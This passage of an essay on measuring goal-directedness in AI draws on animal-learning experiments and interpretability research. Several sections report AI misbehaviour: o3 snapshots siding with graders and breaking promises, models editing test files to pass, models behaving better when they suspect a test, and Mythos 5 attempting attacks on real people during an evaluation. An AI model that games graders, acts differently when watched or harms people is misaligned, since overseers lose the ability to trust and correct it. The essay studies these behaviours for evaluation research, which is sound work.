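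People who searched for the Holy Grail behaved very differently from people wandering at random. Yet they would score zero for the goal of finding it, because the score uses the real effects of their actions and the Grail doesn't exist. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to have an imperfect model of its surroundings, so their method could predict the search from a belief that the Grail might be in the next castle. But the evaluator would then have to guess both the system's beliefs and its goal, and with enough freedom to choose them, could fit almost any behavior.

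Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' approach might deal with the stone and the black hole, because it takes a system's abilities into account. But Everitt and colleagues' formula doesn't give a score for either. A stone at its best does exactly as well as a random policy, so the fraction is zero divided by zero. An undefined score is arguably the right result, as long as nobody replaces it with a zero and reads that as a lack of motivation.

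### Avoiders, long tasks and other agents

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets a score of 0.69 for cheese, the same as one that always runs toward it. MacDermott and colleagues defend the equal scores by arguing that neither behavior is likely to be an accident and that avoiding cheese is a goal too. However, an evaluator testing an AI system for goals about shutdown will want to know whether it seeks shutdown or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix that makes the score negative when the system does worse than chance. Everitt and colleagues' score already works this way.

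Scores from different tasks are also hard to compare. The maximum score is the sum of $\log n_t$ over the choices, so it grows with the number of choices and the number of options at each one. A mouse that goes the right way 80 percent of the time at each of ten junctions scores 1.9, while a mouse that makes the right choice at its only junction scores 0.69. A language model that picks from 50,000 tokens could score up to 10.8 for a single token. The odds for "agent" over "device" can also grow with the length of the path, which probably helps explain why the triangle's clumsy trip to the blue balloon gave stronger evidence than its direct trip to the magenta one.

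This growth is reasonable if we use the score to judge how confident to be that a system has a goal, because a longer record should make us more confident. To measure how strongly the system pursues the goal, we can divide the score by its maximum, which gives the 80 percent mouse 0.28 whether it faces one junction or ten. Reporting only the raw score of an AI agent on a long task may make the agent sound far more single-minded than it is.

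Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about other agents is harder to answer. They imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may be reasoning about the first mouse too. The single-agent models behind these scores don't allow for this. Extensions from game theory do, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

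An evaluator can avoid this problem by holding the other mouse's policy fixed and treating it as part of the environment, but the resulting score is valid only for that policy. Similarly, if we score a recommender by treating its users' habits as fixed, the score is valid only for those habits. Users may learn what their clicks lead to and start clicking differently.

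## Testing whether behavior depends on its outcome

Maximum entropy goal-directedness and the other behavioral scores are based on what a system did under the conditions it happened to meet. Kenton and colleagues object that such methods can mistake an accident for agency, because a rock that exactly fits a pipe blocks the water just as something that wanted to stop it would.

Observation has the same weakness with animals. Suppose one rat presses a lever because it wants the food that follows, and another presses out of habit. As long as pressing brings food that the rats like, both will keep pressing, and even long recordings would fit both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change what pressing leads to or how much the rats want it, whereas Pfungst changed what the horse could see. The rat that presses for the food should then stop, while the other should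 carry on.

### A belief and a desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out what such an experiment has to establish. They argued that we should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if the action depends on a belief that it causes some outcome and on a desire for that outcome. The belief and desire must also combine rationally. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they defended this proposal against the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff, who thought it paid too little attention to how animals evolved and live.

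Each condition suggests an intervention. If the belief matters, the action should decline once it no longer causes the outcome. If the desire matters, the action should decline once the animal no longer wants the outcome. Behavior must meet both conditions to count as goal-directed. Hunger might make a rat more active in general, for example, so that it bumps into the lever more often. Its pressing would then depend on wanting food, without any belief about what the lever does.

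### Outcome devaluation

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic test of desire in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. Then, with the lever out of reach, they made some rats averse to the earned pellets and the others averse to the free ones, by following those pellets with an injection that causes nausea. Finally, they gave the lever back but delivered no pellets. The rats averse to the earned pellets pressed less than the rats averse to the free ones.

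All the rats had been sick and had lost their taste for some food, so neither illness nor a poor appetite explains the difference. The final test also had to leave out the pellets, because a rat that got a nauseating pellet after every press could learn to stop by trial and error. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* describes the same precaution in research on infants, who learn two actions with different effects and then choose between the actions without seeing either effect. Adams and Dickinson's rats must somehow have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets.

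In a later design, each animal serves as its own control. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a rat that learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then gives the rat as much as it wants of one of these foods. A full stomach might make the rat do both actions less, but only a rat that knows which action brings which food should cut back on one more than the other.

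Whether an animal passes the test can depend on how much training it has had. Adams (1982) found that rats which had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets were devalued, but rats which had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose pellets had not been devalued. With enough repetition, the action had become a habit. A result from one point in a system's training therefore may not hold later.

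### Contingency degradation

The test of belief leaves the food as attractive as before and breaks its connection with the action. The strength of that connection is the difference between how likely the outcome $O$ is with the action $A$ and without it:

$$\Delta P = P(O \mid A) - P(O \mid \neg A)$$

Suppose a pellet arrives with probability 0.05 in any second when the rat presses, and never otherwise. Then $\Delta P$ is 0.05. If the experimenter starts delivering free pellets with probability 0.05 in the seconds when the rat doesn't press, $\Delta P$ falls to zero. Pressing brings as many pellets as before, but the rat would get just as many by sitting still. Animals typically press less after this change.

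They might, however, press less just because they are full or busy eating. *Controlling one's world*, a study of marmosets, dealt with this by using two juices, each of which the monkeys had learned to get by a different action. Testing ran in four-day blocks. On the first two days, the monkeys worked for each juice in separate sessions. On the last two, the researchers also gave them free juice. In one session it was the same juice the monkeys were working for, which made the work pointless, and in the other it was different. The researchers counted the monkeys as goal-directed if they worked less when the juices matched than when they didn't. Summerfield and colleagues find that much research on scheming lacks this kind of control.

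### Chicks in the looking-glass world

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested something that seems to need no test at all, a hungry animal running to its food. He put 40 chicks one at a time in a straight runway with a familiar food cup, which moved in the same direction as the chick. If a chick takes a step of length $x$ toward the cup and the cup moves $k$ times as far, the gap between them changes by

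$$(k - 1)\,x$$

For 20 control chicks, $k$ was one half, so each step toward the cup closed the gap by half a step. For the other 20, $k$ was 2, so each step toward the cup left it one step farther away. If they walked away, the cup followed at twice their speed and caught up. Hershberger borrowed the idea from Lewis Carroll's looking-glass world, where Alice has to walk away from a place to reach it.

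The control chicks did well. The others had great trouble learning to turn around, with a success rate of about 30 percent, according to Heyes and Dickinson.

These chicks' running seems to depend very little on whether it brings the food closer, though in a normal runway they would have looked goal-directed. There, a hungry chick runs to its food from wherever it starts, which is plasticity, and gets back on course if pushed aside, which is persistence. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* attributes the difficulty to a Pavlovian bias. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food although salivating did nothing to produce it, and the sight of food similarly draws a chick forward regardless of what moving forward achieves.

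Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks might have believed that approaching the cup would get them food, and that succeeding 30 percent of the time was enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson replied with data from a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal that food was coming. They then changed the setup so that any peck at the signal canceled the food. The pigeon pecked, got nothing and gradually stopped. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A belief that pecking brings food can't explain why the pigeon started pecking again after getting food only when it didn't peck. Its behavior makes sense only if the signal itself attracts pecks.

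I find their reply convincing for the pigeon — but a strong impulse can also hide a correct belief.

People tracing a shape while watching their hand in a mirror also go the wrong way at first, even though they know what they are trying to do. Failing a test like Hershberger's is therefore weaker evidence against a goal than passing it would be for one.

Heyes and Dickinson also explain that outside a laboratory, walking toward food nearly always brings it closer, so the approach could have evolved without the chick having any belief about its effects. In the chick's normal surroundings, the behavior looks rational whether or not the chick has that belief. Only an unusual situation can distinguish the two explanations.

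### Stored values and plans

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan connected the difference between habits and goal-directed actions to two kinds of reinforcement learning. One kind stores, or caches, a single value for each action and adjusts it a little after every try:

$$Q(\text{press}) \leftarrow Q(\text{press}) + \alpha\,\big(r - Q(\text{press})\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward that followed and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. The other kind learns a model of what each action leads to, and works out the action's value when it has to choose:

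$$Q(\text{press}) = \sum_o P(o \mid \text{press})\, u(o)$$

where $u(o)$ is the current worth of outcome $o$.

Suppose pressing the lever always brings a pellet worth 1, so both learners come to value a press at 1. The pellet's worth then drops to −1 while they are away from the lever. The planner immediately values a press at −1 and never presses again. The other learner's cached value stays at 1 because it changes only after a press. In a test without pellets, each press brings a reward of 0, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the cached value is still about 0.35 after ten presses. This learner will eventually stop too, which is another reason to compare devalued rats with a control group instead of waiting for them to quit.

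Contingency degradation separates the two learners less clearly. If a cached-value learner also stores a value for waiting, free pellets will gradually raise that value until pressing is no longer worth the effort. So a slow decline in pressing shows that the system learns from the consequences of its actions, but not that it anticipates them.

A cached-value learner can pass a devaluation test if it has experienced the devalued condition before. A robot trained with both full and empty batteries could store separate values for each, and would then stop visiting its charger when its battery was full, without any planning. The test must therefore use a change that is new to the system. This is hard to ensure for language models, because their training text describes many people who stop working for something they no longer want.

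### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This definition covers both kinds of intervention. They also give a procedure for using experiments to identify which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for.

In their example, a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares chooses to go left or right. This choice is the variable $D$. The floor is icy, so the mouse's new position $X$ matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility $U$ is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

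The graph first shows how the variables affect one another in a single trial, $D \rightarrow X \rightarrow U$. Each variable also has a node for the rule that determines it. $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's policy, $\tilde{X}$ is how the ice behaves, and $\tilde{U}$ is where the cheese tends to be. The experimenter changes one rule while holding the others fixed, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and draws an arrow from the changed rule to any rule that changes in response.

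If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. The interventions change these odds as follows:

| Change that the mouse learns about | Chance of cheese going right | Chance going left | Mouse's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese now usually on the left ($q = 0.1$) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
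| Ice now usually reverses the move ($p = 0.25$) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice reverses the move, but position no longer affects getting cheese | Same as left | Same as right | No reason to change |
| Cheese moves, but the mouse's choice no longer affects its position | Same as left | Same as right | No reason to change |

Moving the cheese or changing the ice changes the policy, so arrows run from $\tilde{U}$ and $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$. These arrows run opposite to those of a single trial, because the policy depends on what comes after the choice.

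The last two rows separate ends from means. The mouse stops responding to the ice when its position doesn't affect whether it gets cheese, so position was only a means. Nothing in the graph comes after $U$, so the mouse's response to the cheese can't be a means to anything further. That response does disappear when the mouse's choices have no effect, as it should if the policy is there to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that meets both requirements "terminal". A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its rule, and a utility if one leaves its rule. Here the procedure identifies $D$ as the decision and $U$ as its purpose, which nobody could have learned by watching the mouse go right.

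They prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under some strong assumptions. For example, the agent must choose optimally after every intervention, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on the preceding ones in any way at all. These assumptions are most realistic in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run.

The mouse must also be able to find out about the change. If someone moves the cheese for one trial without warning, even a mouse that is perfect at seeking cheese will go the wrong way. Developers usually freeze an AI's policy after training, so it can't adapt to new consequences. By this definition the frozen policy is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy if the consequences had been different. Similarly, if food had always moved away from birds that chased it, evolution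 would presumably have produced chicks, unlike Hershberger's, that move away from food to reach it. Kenton and colleagues think that we often need to include the process that created a system, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. Heyes and Dickinson insist on leaving it out, since they want to know whether the individual animal is rational. The difference matters to evaluators because a system whose flexibility lies entirely in its training won't find a new route to its goal when operators block the old one, but retraining it may produce a version that does.

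A language model falls in between. Even when its weights are frozen, it can read in its prompt that an action now has a different effect and act accordingly.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Experimenters can also change what a model believes about the consequences of its actions without changing the consequences themselves. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) to find out whether models try to please their graders, the automated processes that score their outputs, for instance during reinforcement learning. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what its developers want will behave identically to one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behavior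 depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

They instilled these beliefs by training models on two sets of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, with roughly 4,600 documents in each set. One set described graders that favor list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python code. The other described company leaders who insist on longer for-loops. The documents described what graders or leaders prefer but never how AI models behave, because a model could have imitated such behavior without caring about the grader.

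For each comparison, the researchers trained two copies of a model. One learned that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and that some other authority $D$ prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy's code has the feature, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European Union law, which was included as a control that should matter little.

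Teaching the model that two authorities have opposite preferences fixed a flaw in an earlier version of the experiment. In that version, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it only that EU law prefers comprehensions. The model concluded in its reasoning that the leadership must endorse EU law, and it switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model might follow the grader because it infers what users want from the grader's preference. It can't make that inference if it has also learned that users want the opposite.

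To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified each model's target correctly every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the training was too weak to reverse this.

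They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken during a training run that focused on capabilities and left out safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over each other authority grew during training, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Choices between two authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the later snapshots weren't simply easier to influence.

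Style preferences are harmless, so the researchers also tried honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the work. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
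|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by almost 70 late in training. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports. The 87 percent is close to how often the late snapshot broke its promise before it had seen any invented documents, so teaching it that the grader rewards finishing the task didn't make it less honest. But it kept its word strikingly well when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

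Training that rewards cheating strengthens the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. In the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the unmodified model.

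More training made Adams's rats less sensitive to the outcome but made o3 more sensitive to the grader. This is probably because the rats repeated one action for one reward, and a habit was enough for that. A model is trained on thousands of different tasks, and working out what the grader rewards helps with nearly all of them.

In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, the study tests the belief much more directly than the desire. It changed what the models believed would earn the grader's approval but never made that approval less valuable. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid modification. To test devaluation, researchers could try to convince a model that scores can no longer affect its training, then see whether it still sides with the grader.

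The evidence about the effect of training also comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, so a null result in a new model might mean that the method hadn't worked.

### Devaluing the wrong thing

Any of these tests can miss a real goal if the experimenter changes the wrong outcome or wrongly thinks a change has worked. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of making rats thirsty instead of hungry to change how much they want sugar solution. Dickinson and Gerard Dawson had found that this switch changes how rats work for food and sugar solution if they have previously consumed both while thirsty. The rats apparently have to learn by experience what each is worth to them in that state. A researcher who didn't know this might see rats without that experience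 work exactly as before, and conclude that their work was not goal-directed.

With AI systems, the candidates are harder to list. Højmark and colleagues compared four authorities and note that a model might be influenced more by one they left out, such as OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. An action can also serve several goals. If a recommender shows angry posts because they bring both clicks and longer visits, it may keep showing them after the reward for clicks is removed. Kenton and colleagues' procedure also needs the right variables, because it can find a decision only if the graph includes the decision's purpose or some step on the way to it.

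Heyes and Dickinson warn against relying too heavily on this excuse. If we can explain away every failed test by saying that the experimenter changed the wrong thing, no result will count as evidence against a goal. An evaluator can guard against this by deciding before the test which result would count as a failure, and by checking separately that the change took hold, for instance by offering the rat the devalued pellet to see if it refuses.

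### Systems that notice the test

Unlike a rat, a language model may have read about devaluation experiments, and a reward-seeking model has a reason to hide that it seeks reward. In some of Højmark and colleagues' examples, models treated a grader's preference stated in their prompt as a trap. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The usual method would have counted it as loyal to users. This is partly why the researchers instilled beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt, though they warn that future models may notice that too.

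Models now very often consider whether they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

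A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure whether models act on it by having an investigator examine the model's internal states and a judge score whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness had done so in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

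The direct way to test whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested is to vary that belief. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the start of a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The environment was an obvious trap meant to elicit cheating. With the extra line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work and from the one line that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments. The line might also work as a hint to behave well, whether or not the model believes it. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary benchmark task that nobody had designed as a trap, which suggests that its good record on traps is a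 poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

A mention of a test in a model's reasoning is not enough reason to dismiss bad behavior. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

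## Looking for goals and plans inside a network

If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, evaluators can learn only a limited amount from its behavior. They can also look inside it, as a mechanistic criterion requires. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record all of these numbers and change them while the network is running. But the numbers are unlabeled, so the hard part is working out what they represent.

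### Finding information and showing that a network uses it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and converts the sums into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations. Training adjusts only the probe's weights $W$ and $b$, not the network. If the probe gives the right answers on new inputs, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, you can tell from a car's warm hood that someone has just driven it, but the warmth doesn't help the car move.

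Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in particular activations. Researchers run the network on two different inputs, copy those activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes to match the run they came from.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied both methods to rhyming couplets. They gave language models a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and let them write the second, which might end in "night". The largest model in each of three families showed what looks like a plan. A linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the second line had begun, and did so better than a probe on the first word of that line.

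The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that rhymed on a different sound. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at the best layer switched the second line to the new rhyme 63 percent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never did. These two models switched when the researchers instead replaced the activations at the last word of the first line, so they apparently get the rhyme directly from "fright" when they produce the rhyming word. Information about the rhyme had reached the line break, but these models didn't rely on it there. The 63 percent comes from only five pairs of couplets and could be as low as 48 or as high as 78, but the difference between the models is too large to be due to chance.

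### Mine and yours

Players of the board game Othello take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of legal moves. The network received only the names of squares, such as "A4", without the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained only on games with three of the four possible opening moves did almost as well.

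The researchers trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white, to test whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of the squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, got as few as 1.7 percent wrong. A more powerful probe might compute the board by itself, but the same probes got about 26 percent wrong on an untrained network, so Othello-GPT must have done most of the computation. The researchers concluded that it represented the board in a nonlinear form.

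Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a much simpler representation of the board in Othello-GPT by training linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. They chose these labels because Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it. The probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy. Linear probes for black and white reached only 75 percent, about what one would get by recognizing the empty squares and guessing the color of every disc.

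This is because a disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. A weighted sum can't express this condition, even with both facts as inputs. The extra layer in Li and colleagues' better probes had been translating the network's categories into human ones. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, most people would picture the board in terms of black and white, but the rules for legal moves only need to distinguish "my piece" from the opponent's.

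Both teams also showed that the network uses its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations for a square that held an opponent's disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors from 2.7 to 0.10, about as few as with Li and colleagues' more elaborate method. Both teams made their changes at several layers. Li and colleagues explain that changing only one layer is unlikely to work, because later layers also draw on information from earlier positions that still reflects the old board.

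The finding has held up well in other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout, with very similar features.

A probe may fail only because the researchers tested for the wrong distinction. For example, they might check whether a model distinguishes its users from its developers and find nothing clear because the model instead tracks who wrote the latest instruction. Biologists have the same problem when they study animals with unfamiliar senses, but in a network the unfamiliar categories are in the internal processing as well as in the inputs and outputs.

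### Judging a model by its own map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses probes to study how an agent pursues a goal. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move one step at a time through square grids with walls. The model received the whole grid as text and was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97 percent on the smallest grids, 7 squares on a side, to 79 percent on the largest, 15 on a side. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as moving right.

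A useless key had more influence on the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. In grids with two equally short paths, it picked up a key that lay on one of them 67 percent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent in the same grids without a key.

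The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training text. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it explained at length how keys open doors and stressed that the agent must get the key first. Removing that explanation would be an easy way to test whether the prompt contributed.

To decode what the model represented about the grid, the researchers recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. A probe took these activations and the coordinates of one square, and classified the square as a wall, open, the goal, the agent or outside the grid. Repeating this for every square produced a map. A nonlinear probe classified about 70 to 76 percent of the squares correctly, while a linear probe managed 39 percent. The maps usually marked the agent and the goal in roughly the right place, but they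 also marked neighboring squares and showed walls poorly. The square rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on its decoded map. Suppose the goal is to the right of the agent, but the map shows it straight above. Moving up is a mistake in the real grid, but it is correct for an agent that has that map and wants to reach the goal. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were correct on the decoded map. The share varied from 37 percent in the most maze-like grids to 88 percent in fairly open ones.

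This kind of comparison is especially important when a system perceives the world differently from us, because a move that looks like a mistake to us may make sense given what the system has detected. If we could only observe behavior, as in the search for the Holy Grail, we would have to guess both the system's beliefs and its goal. Decoding the beliefs from the system's internals gives us independent evidence about them.

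How independent it is depends on the probe. The researchers trained theirs to reproduce the real grid, so an error in a decoded map may come from the probe rather than the model. Their figures suggest that this happened often. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, from 61 percent on the largest grids to 87 percent on the smallest were right in the real grid. In those cases the model was probably using information that the probe had missed. A mistaken move will also sometimes look right on an inaccurate map by chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid. The 57.9 percent would be more convincing alongside the figure for randomly blurred maps.

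The researchers also tried to decode plans. They trained a second kind of probe to predict the model's next ten moves at once, so that it couldn't just continue a pattern from its own earlier guesses. The best probe got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases, which is far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing but hardly a detailed plan. Beyond four moves, the probes did better with activations from before the reasoning. The accuracy of the decoded maps also fell after the reasoning, from about 75 to 60 percent. The researchers think that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the general layout to the next move.

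Their patching experiments don't yet show that the model uses the map. They moved the agent or the goal in a small grid so that the best move changed, then copied activations from one version into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers together did change it, but only at the tokens of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the whole grid is close to giving the model a different grid, so a change is expected and tells us little about where the model stores its map. The information may be spread over many layers, as in Othello-GPT.

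### Plans in a warehouse

The evidence that a network uses its plans is much stronger for agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto targets. The worker can't pull the boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through future moves.

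The researchers trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction, if any, from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which it will next push a box off it. Both depend on what the agent does later, so a probe can't get them directly from the board, and probes given only the board did far worse. When they drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

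The researchers could also watch the paths develop. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the agent sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate.

For the causal test, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They discouraged this by adding the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and added the direction for the first step of the long route where that route began:

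$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the activations for the square at $(x,y)$ and $w_k$ is the probe's direction for the answer $k$. As a control, they added random directions of similar size. The agent solved the level by the long route this often:

| Layer changed | Agent's path | Agent's path, random control | Box's path | Box's path, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
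| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Results of the random control varied widely between random directions, so the first layer's effect on the box's path is less certain than the other results. But these results are hard to explain unless the agent acts on the plans that the probes decode. Changing a single layer was enough here, unlike in GPT-OSS-20B. This may be because the agent's memory has the same layout as the board and because the researchers repeated the change on the short route at every step.

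The interventions changed how the agent got the boxes to the targets, but not whether it tried to, so they are evidence of planning but don't identify the goal. A similar experiment could test the goal by making the agent represent an empty square as a target and seeing whether it brings a box there.

### Planned words

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a language model plans without writing the plan down. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes the model to produce that word, and the same representation must cause it to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Decoding a future word from the model isn't enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which needs no plan.

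Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic are credited with the first evidence of planning inside a language model. In 2025 they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each tend to go with one recognizable concept. At the line break, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time.

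This looks like a small case of plasticity, since the model wrote a new line that led to the new ending instead of just putting the word at the end of the old line. But the team found planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Either the model improvised the others or the method missed its plans.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for shorter plans in Qwen-3 models of different sizes. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to write "an" before it gets to "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly, but did so less often when the researchers suppressed its features for "accountant". Strengthening such features made models write "an" in cases they had got wrong. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also had some of these features, even though they often chose the wrong word.

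Even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead when they wrote couplets. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that signs of planning for rhymes and answers increase with both model size and instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. All of these models are much weaker than the best current ones, which may well plan further ahead. Planning the end of a line is also very different from planning to deceive an operator, although Hanna and Ameisen mention scheming as a reason to study unwritten plans.

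### Audits with a known answer

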